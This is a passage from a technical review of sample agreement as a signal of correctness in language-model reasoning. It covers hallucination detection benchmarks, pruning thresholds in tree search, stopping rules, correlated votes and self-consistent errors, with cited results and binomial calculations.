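The paper then graded answers with GPT-4o-mini, which it had checked against three human annotators on 200 answers. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o-mini far more than with ROUGE-L, though the sample deliberately included many answers on which the two graders differed. With this grader, the score for perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's words are under its own predictions, fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for Mistral on one dataset. That is a drop of 31% from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides by the lower score.

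Semantic entropy held up better. Its average over three datasets went from 0.751 to 0.760 with Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.782 to 0.712 with Mistral. But simple measures of length came close to it. These are average AUROCs under the new grading, with five example answers in the prompt:

| Signal | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
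| Average length of the samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of a single answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

With Mistral, semantic entropy used ten samples, but its AUROC was only 0.039 higher than that of counting the words in one answer, which needs no extra samples. Any test of agreement should therefore include length as a baseline, particularly for reasoning steps, whose length varies widely.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting hallucinations on 12 models and six collections of text. In several widely used collections, a simple comparison of texts could detect hallucinations almost perfectly, without any information from inside the model, because of how the collections were built. Under controlled conditions, most established methods did little better than chance. The consistent exceptions were two probes that were trained on labelled examples and do not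 use agreement, one of which the paper introduced.

### Agreement compared with other confidence signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared three signals across 30 experimental cells. Each cell pairs one of five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, with one of six sets of factual or mathematical questions. They asked each model to state its confidence, trained a probe on its internal state, and measured agreement among ten samples at temperature 0.8. All three signals were available for only 842 test questions, from 10 of the 30 cells:

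| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |

Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and actual accuracy. Resolution measures how much actual accuracy varies between answers with different predictions, and higher is better. The Brier score combines the two by averaging the squared difference between the predicted chance of being right and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.

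The models answered about 28% of these questions correctly. Always predicting 28% would give no calibration error, but also no resolution and a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence was somewhat similar to this constant forecast, because it stayed close to the average and separated right from wrong answers poorly. The highest possible resolution is also 0.202. Agreement reached about 31% of this maximum and stated confidence about 16%.

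Ghosh and colleagues conclude that agreement was the most informative single signal they measured, but the result has some limits for pruning. They calibrated the scores separately in each cell, so the scores also reflect how hard each cell is. After calibration, the pooled correlation between stated confidence and the probe rose from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because the cells differ in difficulty. These differences may also account for part of each signal's resolution. The study covers one family of fairly small models and gives each question a single score.

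In newer reasoning models, the order of the signals can reverse. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three such models on 17 tasks. Their agreement signal was the share of samples that gave the majority answer. For stated confidence, they averaged what the model reported across the samples behind that answer. The third signal was the mean of these two:

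| Tasks | Agreement, 8 samples | Stated confidence, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples | Both, 8 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 0.794 | 0.814 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technology | 0.755 | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The two signals combined worked better with two samples than either did alone with eight. Agreement still had the higher AUROC on some tasks, including law (0.668 against 0.594) and the AIME competition problems (0.900 against 0.817), although the AIME set has only 60 problems.

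The two studies used different models and asked for confidence in different ways. The way confidence is requested can matter a lot. When Ghosh and colleagues requested it in three formats, the highest correlation between any two was 0.25. Agreement may also have become less informative. At equal token budgets, Del and colleagues found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length than when it answered with little reasoning. This fits Althoubi's finding that reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike.

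Agreement can also predict correctness poorly in very small models. Cherif tested four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters on 600 answers, using five samples for each. Self-consistency had a pooled AUROC of 0.638, compared with 0.688 for asking the model to evaluate itself. Semantic entropy tended to give correct answers higher hallucination scores than hallucinated ones. The share of hallucinated answers varied 37-fold between subject areas, so these pooled figures depend heavily on how well each score distinguishes between subjects.

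The tests of the consistency hypothesis come closer to what pruning requires, because they can compare samples from the same question. Xiao and colleagues divide a dataset into groups of questions and run a significance test of the hypothesis on each group, then repeat this with smaller groups until each has only one question. A single group covering the whole dataset has the same weakness as a pooled AUROC, since correct samples come mostly from easy questions, where most samples are alike. With one question per group, difficulty is constant, but there may be too few samples for a significant result.

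Their method can also use ROUGE-L to grade answers for correctness, and one of their similarity measures, the Jaccard index, counts shared words. Two samples that share many words with the reference answer will often share words with each other. Some of the measured link between similarity and correctness could therefore come from the grading.

### Steps

The most relevant studies do not directly test whether agreement predicts the correctness of individual steps. They evaluate whole solutions, sample opinions about an existing step, or use the final answer as the label.

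*Enhancing Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models with Self-Consistency-Based Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Bo and Fang, 2025) extends self-consistency to the statements within a solution. Its structured method samples several complete solutions and computes three scores. The first is the share of solutions that contain a given statement, and the second is the share in which one particular statement leads to another. The third is the similarity between the solutions when each is represented as a graph of statements.

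They tested the method with GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini Ultra and Mixtral 8x22B. These are some of the results:

| Measure | Single sample | Majority vote | Structured method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid proofs | 62.4% | 67.8% | 79.1% |
| Precision of proof steps | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Equivalent algebraic expressions | 65.7% | 70.3% | 81.2% |
| Accuracy of algebraic steps | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

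The gains can't all be due to agreement, because the score also includes a check that each deduction follows from its premises in proofs, and a check of equivalence by symbolic computation in algebra. Both checks can reject a step that every sample contains. The paper doesn't report how the method performs without them.

Twelve mathematics professionals also rated 240 outputs. The full score correlated at 0.87 with their correctness ratings, and the share of solutions containing each statement correlated at 0.73 by itself. The professionals rated whole outputs, so their ratings can't be used to check whether a low score identifies the wrong step.

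Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports that valid proofs rose by 8.3% over a single sample, but its results show a rise of 16.7 percentage points. For algebraic expressions, it gives 9.6% where the results show 15.5 points. It also lists a correlation of 0.62 with expert ratings for single samples, which have no other samples to agree with. The study's method of comparing steps across solutions is useful, but its numbers are weak evidence that agreement predicts correct steps.

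*Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (Ye, Melo and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,152 human-labelled steps, 129 of which contain errors, from solutions to 150 competition problems. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct judged each step once at low temperature. It then wrote ten more critiques at temperature 1, each ending in a verdict on whether the step contained an error. The method, CoT Entropy, measures how evenly the verdicts are divided.

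CoT Entropy had an AUROC of 0.680 for predicting whether the judge's verdict on a step was right, not whether the step itself was right. The entropy by count is 0.33 nats whether nine of ten critiques find an error or nine of ten find none, so it can help decide when to distrust the judge, but deciding whether to drop a step requires the verdict. The judge was right on about 79% of steps, fewer than the 89% it would have got right by approving every step. The AUROC also pools steps from all 150 problems.

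*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks agreement on the final answer as the reasoning develops, by sampling a few short completions after each step of a chain and computing the entropy of their answers. Entropy fell at every step in 73.7% of the chains, and keeping only those chains raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Selecting chains by entropy at the last step raised it by 2.2 points, and selecting them by length raised it by 2.6. The study had no labels for the steps, so it shows only that a steady fall in entropy predicts a correct final answer.

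*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a preregistered reproduction, found that several design choices change what this method measures, including how the program divides a chain into steps, how many steps it allows, how long the chain may be and what counts as success. The original paper didn't report how much these choices matter. How the program divides a chain also affects tests of sibling agreement, because longer steps contain more claims on which samples can differ.

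*Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that high token entropy can reflect either confusion or a productive search for alternatives. Variety among sibling branches is ambiguous in the same way, so a labelled test should report results separately for prefixes with one valid next step and prefixes with several.

### Search

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses GPT-4o to carry out tasks on copies of real websites, such as finding a particular car in classified advertisements. The agent runs a best-first search, trying actions in the browser and returning to earlier pages when a path looks poor. To score a page, the program gives GPT-4o screenshots of the path so far and asks whether the task has succeeded (1 point), is on track (0.5) or has failed (0). It samples this judgement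 20 times and averages the points.

They varied the evaluator on 200 tasks:

| Evaluator | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, 1 judgement | 28.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 | 32.5% |
| GPT-4o, average of 20 | 37.0% |
| True outcome | 43.5% |

Averaging 20 judgements of each page instead of using one raised success from 28.5% to 37.0%. This gain of 17 tasks is about two-thirds of the improvement over no search. A single judgement can take only three values, so many pages tie, while an average of 20 gives finer and steadier scores. But all 20 judgements concern the same page, so the experiment shows the benefit of averaging a noisy evaluator and doesn't test whether actions the model proposes more often are better.

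The same agent also samples 20 candidate actions at each page and keeps the most frequent ones, usually five. No experiment tested a different selection rule, but one varied the number of actions kept. Keeping five instead of three raised the success rate from 26.0% to 32.0% in trees one step deep, and from 31.5% to 35.0% in trees two steps deep. The less frequent actions were apparently worth trying on some tasks. The wider trees also explored more pages, so the gain may come partly from extra computation.

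The evaluator test also didn't hold computation constant, since 20 judgements use more than one. The paper estimates that scoring a page takes about half as much computation as proposing actions for it. A program that made only one judgement per page could have used the saved computation for a larger search, but the paper doesn't report how well that would have worked.

Even a signal that ranks answers perfectly within a problem may not change the result of a vote. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five samples give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the correct answer with a score of 2. A vote weighted by these scores still chooses the wrong answer by 4 to 2. In their experiments, their method used 82.4% fewer tokens than a vote among 256 samples, and accuracy rose from 78.71% to 79.54%. Most of the reduction in tokens came from using certainty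 to decide how many answers each question needed, which requires only a signal that separates easy questions from hard ones.

Qi and colleagues came closest to a controlled test of agreement in a search when they replaced the agreement score with random numbers. Accuracy fell clearly for one model and barely for another. Hong and colleagues got worse results from pruning the chains least like the others than from random deletion, but they measured similarity by wording rather than meaning. Neither experiment tested a rule that drops the siblings with the lowest agreement scores. A direct test would give that rule and random pruning the same token budget and compare how many problems each solves.

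## Choosing the number of samples and the pruning threshold

Pruning by agreement can keep a wrong step, which wastes computation and may lead to a wrong final answer, or drop a correct one, which may remove the only route to the right answer. Raising the cutoff keeps fewer wrong steps but drops more correct ones. How often each error happens depends on the cutoff, the number of samples and how often the model generates the step, so a user can work out much of the trade-off before running a search.

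### The risk of dropping a correct step

Suppose a program samples n siblings and drops every group with fewer than k members. If each sample has probability p of being the correct step, the size of that step's group follows a binomial distribution, and the rule drops it with probability

$$P(\text{dropped})=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}.$$

With n = 8 and p = 0.5, there are 256 equally likely patterns of hits and misses. The correct step appears at most twice in 37 of them, so a rule with k = 3 drops it about 14% of the time. The same formula gives the chance that a wrong step survives:

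| Rule, with eight samples | Drops correct step, p = 0.7 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.3 | Keeps wrong step, p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Drop groups of fewer than 2 | 0.1% | 4% | 26% | 19% | 50% |
| Drop groups of fewer than 3 | 1% | 14% | 55% | 4% | 20% |
| Drop groups of fewer than 4 | 6% | 36% | 81% | 0.5% | 6% |

The calculation assumes that the program draws the samples independently from the same prefix, and that the comparison groups all the correct samples together with no others. It also assumes that only one next step is correct. If the model instead takes each of two sound steps 35% of the time, the rule with k = 3 drops both about 10% of the time, compared with 1% for a single sound step with p = 0.7. A comparison that wrongly splits one correct step into two groups has the same effect.

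The risk of losing the correct path grows with depth. If the rule keeps the correct step 85.5% of the time at each prefix, the correct path survives five steps with probability 0.855⁵, or about 46%. At p = 0.7 it survives 94% of the time, and at p = 0.3 only 2%. These figures also assume that a loss at one step is independent of a loss at the next. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives bounds that hold without this assumption. The chance that every stage succeeds is at least one minus the sum of the failure rates, and at most the success rate of the worst stage. For five steps at p = 0.5, these bounds are 28% and 86%.

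A user can also start from the survival rate they want. To keep the correct path 90% of the time over five steps, the program can drop the correct step at most 2.1% of the time at each one. If the correct step has p = 0.5 and the program takes eight samples, dropping only groups of one loses that step 4% of the time, which is too often. With 16 samples, the program can drop groups of fewer than four and lose the correct step only 1% of the time. It then also keeps a wrong step with p = 0.1 only 7% of the time, compared with 19% for eight samples.

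More samples help only if the cutoff is below the correct step's true share of samples. Cutoffs of 3 out of 8 and 6 out of 16 are both 37.5%. Going from 8 samples to 16 reduces the chance of pruning the correct step from 14% to 11% when its true share is 50%, but increases it from 55% to 66% when its true share is 30%, because the observed share in a larger sample is more likely to be close to the true share, which in this case is below the cutoff.

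### Making a wrong cut less costly

One remedy is a lower threshold near the root. SEAG's trees had more distinct groups at the first level than at the fourth, so correct steps probably have smaller shares early on. Suppose the correct step has p = 0.3 at the first two levels, 0.5 at the third and 0.7 at the last two. Dropping groups of fewer than three at every level keeps the correct path 17% of the time. Dropping only groups of one at the first three levels, with the original threshold at the last two, raises this to 52%. The tree also becomes wider, because a wrong step with p = 0.2 is now kept half the time at each of the first three levels, up from a fifth.

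If eight samples fall into groups of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1, a rule that requires three members per group drops every branch. Always keeping at least the two or three best steps, even when they score below the threshold, prevents this. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar safeguard in a system that merges the reasoning of several agents into one tree. A model chooses a branch wherever the agents diverge. Because one early mistake could permanently remove the correct branch, the system can optionally keep several branches and choose between their answers at the end.

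Lowering a branch's weight is safer than deleting it. In the weighted vote that Iwase and colleagues tested, each appearance of an answer that fails to return still counts for at least an eighth of a vote, so nine appearances outweigh one answer that did return. In a search, a low weight saves computation only if the program also visits the branch less often, as Monte Carlo tree search does.

The program can also store the steps it drops, with their scores, and return to them if the branches it kept do badly. Storing a few lines of text takes almost no computation compared with generating them. This backtracking lets the program explore a dropped step later, as long as some of the token budget remains.

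### When nothing is left to expand

*Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) shows what can happen without such a reserve. It compares the merging method from *Chopping Trees* with the parallel Monte Carlo tree search on which that method builds, using two Llama models and budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens per problem. When the merging method combines two similar siblings, it removes one and permanently discards that sibling's unexplored continuations.

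With the 3-billion-parameter model and the smallest budget, 1,308 of the 1,319 GSM8K searches ended because the tree had no branches left to extend. Merging scored 23.7%, against 28.4% for the original search. A larger budget didn't help merging, which produced an answer on 42.7% of problems with the smallest budget and 41.7% with the largest, while the original search went from 50.0% to 69.7%. On the other combinations of model and dataset, merging used about 2,000 tokens per problem whatever the budget.

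Running out of branches does harm only when it happens before the search has found a good answer, though. With the 8-billion-parameter model, almost all the GSM8K searches also ended this way, but by then the program had found an answer to about 94% of the problems. On Math500, with the smaller model and 3,000 tokens, merging produced an answer to 68.8% of problems, compared with 29.4% for the original search.

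Mahila and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's embeddings lie closer together, so the same similarity threshold merges more steps that differ. This is plausible, and would mean that a threshold tuned on one model can merge too many steps on another, but they illustrate it only with an invented pair of similarities. The study tested merging similar steps, not dropping steps with low agreement, so it is good evidence about the downsides of permanent deletion but offers little guidance on where to set an agreement cutoff.

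For future systems, Mahila and colleagues propose pruning hard at first, to reach an answer within a small budget, and then adjusting the threshold as the search proceeds. Backtracking mostly reconciles this with the advice to prune gently near the root, where every search begins. The program can prune hard on its first pass, then spend any remaining budget on the early steps it set aside.

### When to stop sampling

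So far the number of samples has been fixed. With a stopping rule, the search instead checks after each sample or small batch whether to draw more. Researchers developed these rules for votes on final answers.

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, which decides when to stop sampling from the counts of the two most frequent answers, v₁ and v₂. It starts with no preference between them and models the leader's true share of their combined votes with a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. It stops when at least 95% of that distribution lies above one half, which happens at counts of 4–0, 6–1, 8–2 or 9–3. If the eight shirt samples were final answers, their 5–2 count would give only 86%, so sampling would continue.

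In *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024), Li, Yuan and colleagues present Early-Stopping Self-Consistency, which samples answers in windows of five or eight and stops when all the answers in a window are the same. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that this rule depends on the latest window, not the running totals.

Both rules save the most samples when the model nearly always gives the same answer. With GPT-4 on GSM8K, Li and colleagues needed 8 samples on average instead of 40. On the harder MATH set, GPT-4 needed 42 instead of 64, while Llama-2-7B, which solved under 8% of those problems, still needed 62.5. Accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 points. Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples on average across 17 datasets and three models, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1 points. The largest reduction, 7.9 times, was on a set of true-or-false logic expressions, where there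 are few possible answers.

The two rules differ most when one answer leads but the rest are scattered. If the leading answer has a probability of one half, all five samples in a window give that answer only 3% of the time, so the window rule usually keeps sampling. Adaptive-Consistency compares the leader only with the runner-up, so it can stop when the leader has eight votes and the runner-up has two, even if ten other samples each gave a different answer.

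Newer rules use more than the counts. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) adds the model's confidence in each answer, which reduced the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7 while accuracy stayed within 0.4 points of self-consistency. Iwase and colleagues found their regeneration method more efficient than the two older rules in most of their 20 settings.

Adaptive-Consistency can err more than 5% of the time despite its 95% threshold, because it checks after every sample and so has many chances to stop by luck. For example, if the model gives each of two answers half the time, the first four samples agree one time in eight. The Martingale Majority Certificate, which *BARS* (2026) reviews, requires a larger lead to allow for repeated checks. But *CITE* (2026) notes that such guarantees apply to the model's distribution of answers, not to whether the answer is correct. *Best-of-∞*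 (2025) proves that, with enough samples, adaptive voting returns the answer the model gives most often. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore expect Adaptive-Consistency to fail wherever self-consistency does.

In a tree search, a program can use these rules to detect when one step has a clear lead. But a clear lead is a reason to continue without branching, which is riskier than choosing a cutoff. Suppose the model takes a wrong step 70% of the time and the correct one 30%. The first four samples are all wrong 24% of the time, and Adaptive-Consistency would then stop before the correct step had appeared. With a fixed cutoff, a program can stop early without changing the outcome, but this saves few samples. For example, with eight samples and a minimum group size of three, it can stop after six identical steps because the last two can't form a group of three.

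Agreement between successive answers from a single chain is a much worse reason to stop. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tested a rule that interrupts one chain at intervals, asks for an answer, and ends the reasoning when three answers in a row match. The answers tended to agree early in the chain, where they were least reliable. They were not independent, because each was based on mostly the same text.

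### Correlated votes and effective sample size

Separate samples can also fail together. For a given question and fixed settings, they are independent in the sense the binomial formula requires. *When More Sampling Hurts* checked this with five sessions of 256 samples per problem, and the success rate on each problem barely changed between sessions. But the success rate differs greatly between problems, and a user doesn't know it in advance. If one sample misreads a question, the others are more likely to misread it too. Votes on the same question are therefore correlated when measured across many questions.

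Let p be the average chance that a vote is correct and γ the correlation between two votes on the same question. The variance of the share of correct votes contains n individual variances of p(1 − p) and n(n − 1) covariances of γp(1 − p). Dividing the total by n², as *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar X)=\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)\gamma\bigr].$$

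Independent votes would have a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The correlated votes therefore vary as much as a smaller number of independent ones would, called the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}.$$

The effective number of independent votes never exceeds 1/γ, however large n becomes. In Aksu's example, 1,000 votes with γ = 0.1 are worth about ten independent ones. Eight votes are worth 4.7 independent votes at γ = 0.1 and 2.1 at γ = 0.4.

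Measured correlations are often higher than 0.1. *When More Sampling Hurts* found values between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama models on GSM8K and MATH, so 10,000 attempts at one problem give about as much information about the model's average accuracy as two independent attempts would. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same items ten times, which makes the ten ratings equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

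Effective sample size describes how well the votes estimate average accuracy, but it doesn't limit how well they identify the model's most probable answer to one question. Extra samples keep helping with the second task. In the same analysis, voting with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH-500 improved up to about 64 samples per problem, far more than the two or three that the correlation would suggest.

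Because of the same variation between questions, using an average p in the binomial formula can badly underestimate the risk of pruning the correct step. Suppose the correct step has p = 0.9 at half the prefixes and p = 0.1 at the other half. The average p is 0.5, for which the earlier table gives a loss of 14%. The actual average loss is 48%, because the rule drops the step 96% of the time when p = 0.1 and almost never when p = 0.9.

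### What more votes cannot fix

Aksu proves a limit on majority voting under a shared cause. Let S stand for everything the votes on a question have in common, such as a misleading phrase or a gap in the training text, and let p(S) be the chance that a vote is correct given that cause. Once S is fixed, the votes are independent, so with enough of them the share of correct votes settles at p(S). The majority is then right if p(S) is above one half and wrong if it is below. As the number of votes grows,

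$$P(\text{majority wrong})\;\to\;P\bigl(p(S)<\tfrac12\bigr),$$

leaving aside exact ties. More samples can't remove the cases in which the shared cause pushes the chance of a correct vote below one half.

For example, suppose a model reads 80% of discount problems properly and gets each of these right with probability 0.9. It tends to misread the other 20%, and gets those right with probability 0.2. Its average accuracy is 76%. Someone who knew only that average, and assumed independence, would expect voting to remove nearly all the errors:

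| Votes | Expected error if independent | Actual error |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 24% | 24% |
| 3 | 15% | 20.2% |
| 5 | 9% | 19.5% |
| 9 | 4% | 19.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% |

The actual error is lowest at five votes. Adding more votes corrects a few remaining mistakes on the first kind of problem but loses more of the answers that were right by luck on the second.

A positive correlation doesn't always create such a floor. If the misread problems still had a 60% chance of a correct vote, the majority would eventually be right on all of them, only more slowly. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, show how much the correlation does reveal. If the average error rate is ε, below one half, the share of questions on which voting fails in the limit is at most

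$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{\gamma\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)+(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)^2}.$$

For an error rate ε of 5.5% and a correlation γ of 0.12, this bound is 3.1%. If the dependence comes from a single shock that sometimes makes every sample copy the same outcome, the floor is γε, or 0.7%. The bound is useful when errors are rare. It helps little in the discount example, where γ is 0.43, because it is 54% and the true floor is 20%.

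The correct answer needs more than half the samples to win a vote only if all the wrong samples agree. If the errors are scattered, it can win with fewer. In the MATH-500 test, the correct answer had more than half the samples on 20% of problems but was the most common answer on 45%. Voting therefore fails only when the shared cause makes one wrong answer more common than the right one. These results are also a reason not to require a majority in a pruning rule, since the correct answer had no majority on more than half of the problems that voting solved.

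### What to estimate from labelled data

A user can measure most of these quantities on a set of prefixes that are correct so far, each with a few dozen siblings labelled right or wrong:

- The share of samples that take a correct step, separately for each prefix and depth. The spread matters as much as the average.
- Both error rates of any cutoff. The program can repeatedly draw eight of the stored siblings and count how often each rule drops every correct step or keeps a wrong one, without generating any new text.
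- The survival rate over a whole path, by running the rule on questions with known solutions. This avoids the assumption that losses at different depths are independent.
- The share of prefixes at which a wrong step is the most common one, which estimates the floor for voting. Close contests need many more samples to settle.
- The correlation γ.

For the last of these, *When More Sampling Hurts* recommends a standard estimate from survey statistics. With M prefixes, n samples at each, a share of correct samples $\hat p_i$ at prefix i and an overall share $\bar p$, it compares the variation between prefixes with the variation within them:

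$$B=\frac{n\sum_i(\hat p_i-\bar p)^2}{M-1},\qquad W=\frac{n\sum_i\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)}{M(n-1)},\qquad \hat\gamma=\frac{B-W}{B+(n-1)W}.$$

If four prefixes have 8, 7, 6 and 1 correct samples out of eight, the between-prefix mean square B is 1.21, the within-prefix mean square W is 0.116, and the estimated correlation between samples from the same prefix is 0.54. The eight samples then give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. In practice, the estimate needs far more than four prefixes. Even with 200 prefixes from different questions, a measured loss of 14% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

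These estimates hold for the model, temperature, prompt and kind of question that produced the data. They can show how often the most common sampled step is wrong, for example at one prefix in ten, but not at which new prefixes this will happen.

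## When all the branches agree on the same error

At some prefixes, every step the model samples contains the same error. The agreement score is then 1 and the semantic entropy is zero, as they are for an easy step that the model gets right every time. No measure based only on how many samples agree can distinguish the two cases.

### How often samples repeat an error

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these errors self-consistent. In their test, a model gives its default answer at temperature 0, then 15 more answers at temperature 0.5. The error is self-consistent if the default answer is wrong and all 16 answers mean the same under two-way entailment. If any sample differs in meaning, the error counts as inconsistent.

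A search with fewer samples will produce more unanimous errors than this definition counts. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, 15 samples will all repeat it only 46% of the time, but eight sibling branches will all repeat it 66% of the time. The low temperature has the opposite effect, because samples at 0.5 agree more than samples at 0.8 or 1.

Tan and colleagues counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Checking for agreement therefore misses a larger share of the errors that larger models make.

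They also tested how well several signals separate errors from correct answers. For each model and dataset, they built one test set with only inconsistent errors and another with the same number of self-consistent ones. These are average AUROCs over four models and two datasets:

| Signal | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.56 |
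| Model's own judgement of its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |

Semantic entropy collapses mostly because of how the test selects answers. The errors were chosen for being unanimous and the correct answers were not, so the errors look more stable. The other rows are more informative because those signals don't count samples, yet they also lost between 0.10 and 0.19. The probes held up best, which suggests that the model's internal state still carries some trace of the error, but training a probe takes labelled examples.

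Li, Dai and Li (2026) report in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that when LLaMA3-8B-Instruct answered questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension set based on Wikipedia, about 12% of its hallucinations were identical in all ten samples. The share would be at least as high if it also included hallucinations that repeated the same meaning in different words.

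### Misconceptions, shortcuts and misleading prompts

Tan and colleagues suspect that self-consistent errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or from biases that supervised training adds, but they tested neither explanation. A medical case study in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) fits the idea. Applying a concept more consistently across related prompts was associated with greater vulnerability to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark performance, since a model that applies its concepts consistently will also do so when a concept is wrong.

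In reasoning problems, branches can agree on an error because they all use the same tempting but wrong method. Suppose a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount, and the task is to find the original price. Adding 20% to $40 takes one line and gives a plausible $48, but 20% off $48 is $38.40. If a model strongly tends to take this shortcut, eight samples can contain eight different explanations of it and still provide no independent support for it.

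A prompt can also mislead a model about something it otherwise gets right. To test this, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected trivia questions and search-engine queries that a model answered correctly at temperature 0 and in five further samples. They put extra text before each question. One version was a chatty request for help with a school project. The other contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes and described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test. The researchers then counted the wrong answers for which the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

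Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations exceeded the certainty threshold, depending on the model and the measure of certainty. This range covers only errors that these prompts caused on questions the model could answer, so it doesn't estimate the share among errors in general. With Mistral-7B on the trivia questions, the confident errors under the two prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random sets of hallucinations of the same size. Simhi and colleagues also compared three ways of catching the errors, and measuring the diversity of the model's samples missed the most.

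In a search, the question is part of every prefix, so a distracting sentence in it can affect every branch.

### How post-training narrows the samples

After learning to predict text, most models go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and to produce preferred kinds of answer. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. It counts an error as confident if the tokens of the wrong answer have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95. The original models each made 38 to 104 confident errors, and the post-trained versions made 560 to 2,061, or 10 to 35 times as many. The paper's counts vary between analyses (the same Mistral model has 1,366 confident errors in one and 1,630 in another), but the increase is large in all of them.

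For one version of Llama-3.1-8B, the developers released the model after each stage of post-training, which shows where the confidence comes from:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Wrong share of confident answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before post-training | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| After training on example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| After training on preferred and rejected answers | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
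| After training with automatically checked rewards | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Most of the additional confident answers were correct, but confident errors grew proportionally faster, so confidence became a weaker sign that an answer was correct.

Huang and colleagues sampled ten more answers to questions on which the post-trained Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B had made confident errors. At temperature 0.7, 68.4% of Mistral-7B's errors and 72.3% of Qwen3-8B's persisted. Agreement therefore barely separated 500 confident errors from 500 confident correct answers, with AUROCs of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen3-8B.

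The entropy of the model's final layer did better, at 0.686 and 0.732. Entropy measures how the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, including whether the probability not given to the leading token goes to one alternative or to many. But the probability of the answer's tokens did nearly as well (0.661 and 0.723), so looking beyond the leading token added little.

The test included only confident answers, so it doesn't measure how agreement performs on ordinary ones. Errors among the confident answers were hard to find. Discarding the 20% of Mistral's confident answers with the highest entropy raised accuracy only from 74.6% to 77.7%. In a separate test with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, filtering by agreement among ten samples removed 6.8% of the confident errors while keeping 97.4% of the correct answers.

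### Training a model to vary its wrong answers

If training can narrow a model's outputs, further training might widen them again. Li, Dai and Li tried two methods. One trains the model on several wordings of the right answer to each question. The other trains it on pairs of lists to prefer the one with varied wordings over the one with near-copies.

Both methods teach the model to vary only its wording, but after training on several wordings, its answers also varied more in meaning. The increase was largest when the model was hallucinating. At a cutoff that accepted 80% of correct answers, the share of hallucinations accepted fell from 33.7% to 19.0% on NQ-Open, a set of search-engine queries, and from 30.3% to 22.4% on SQuAD.

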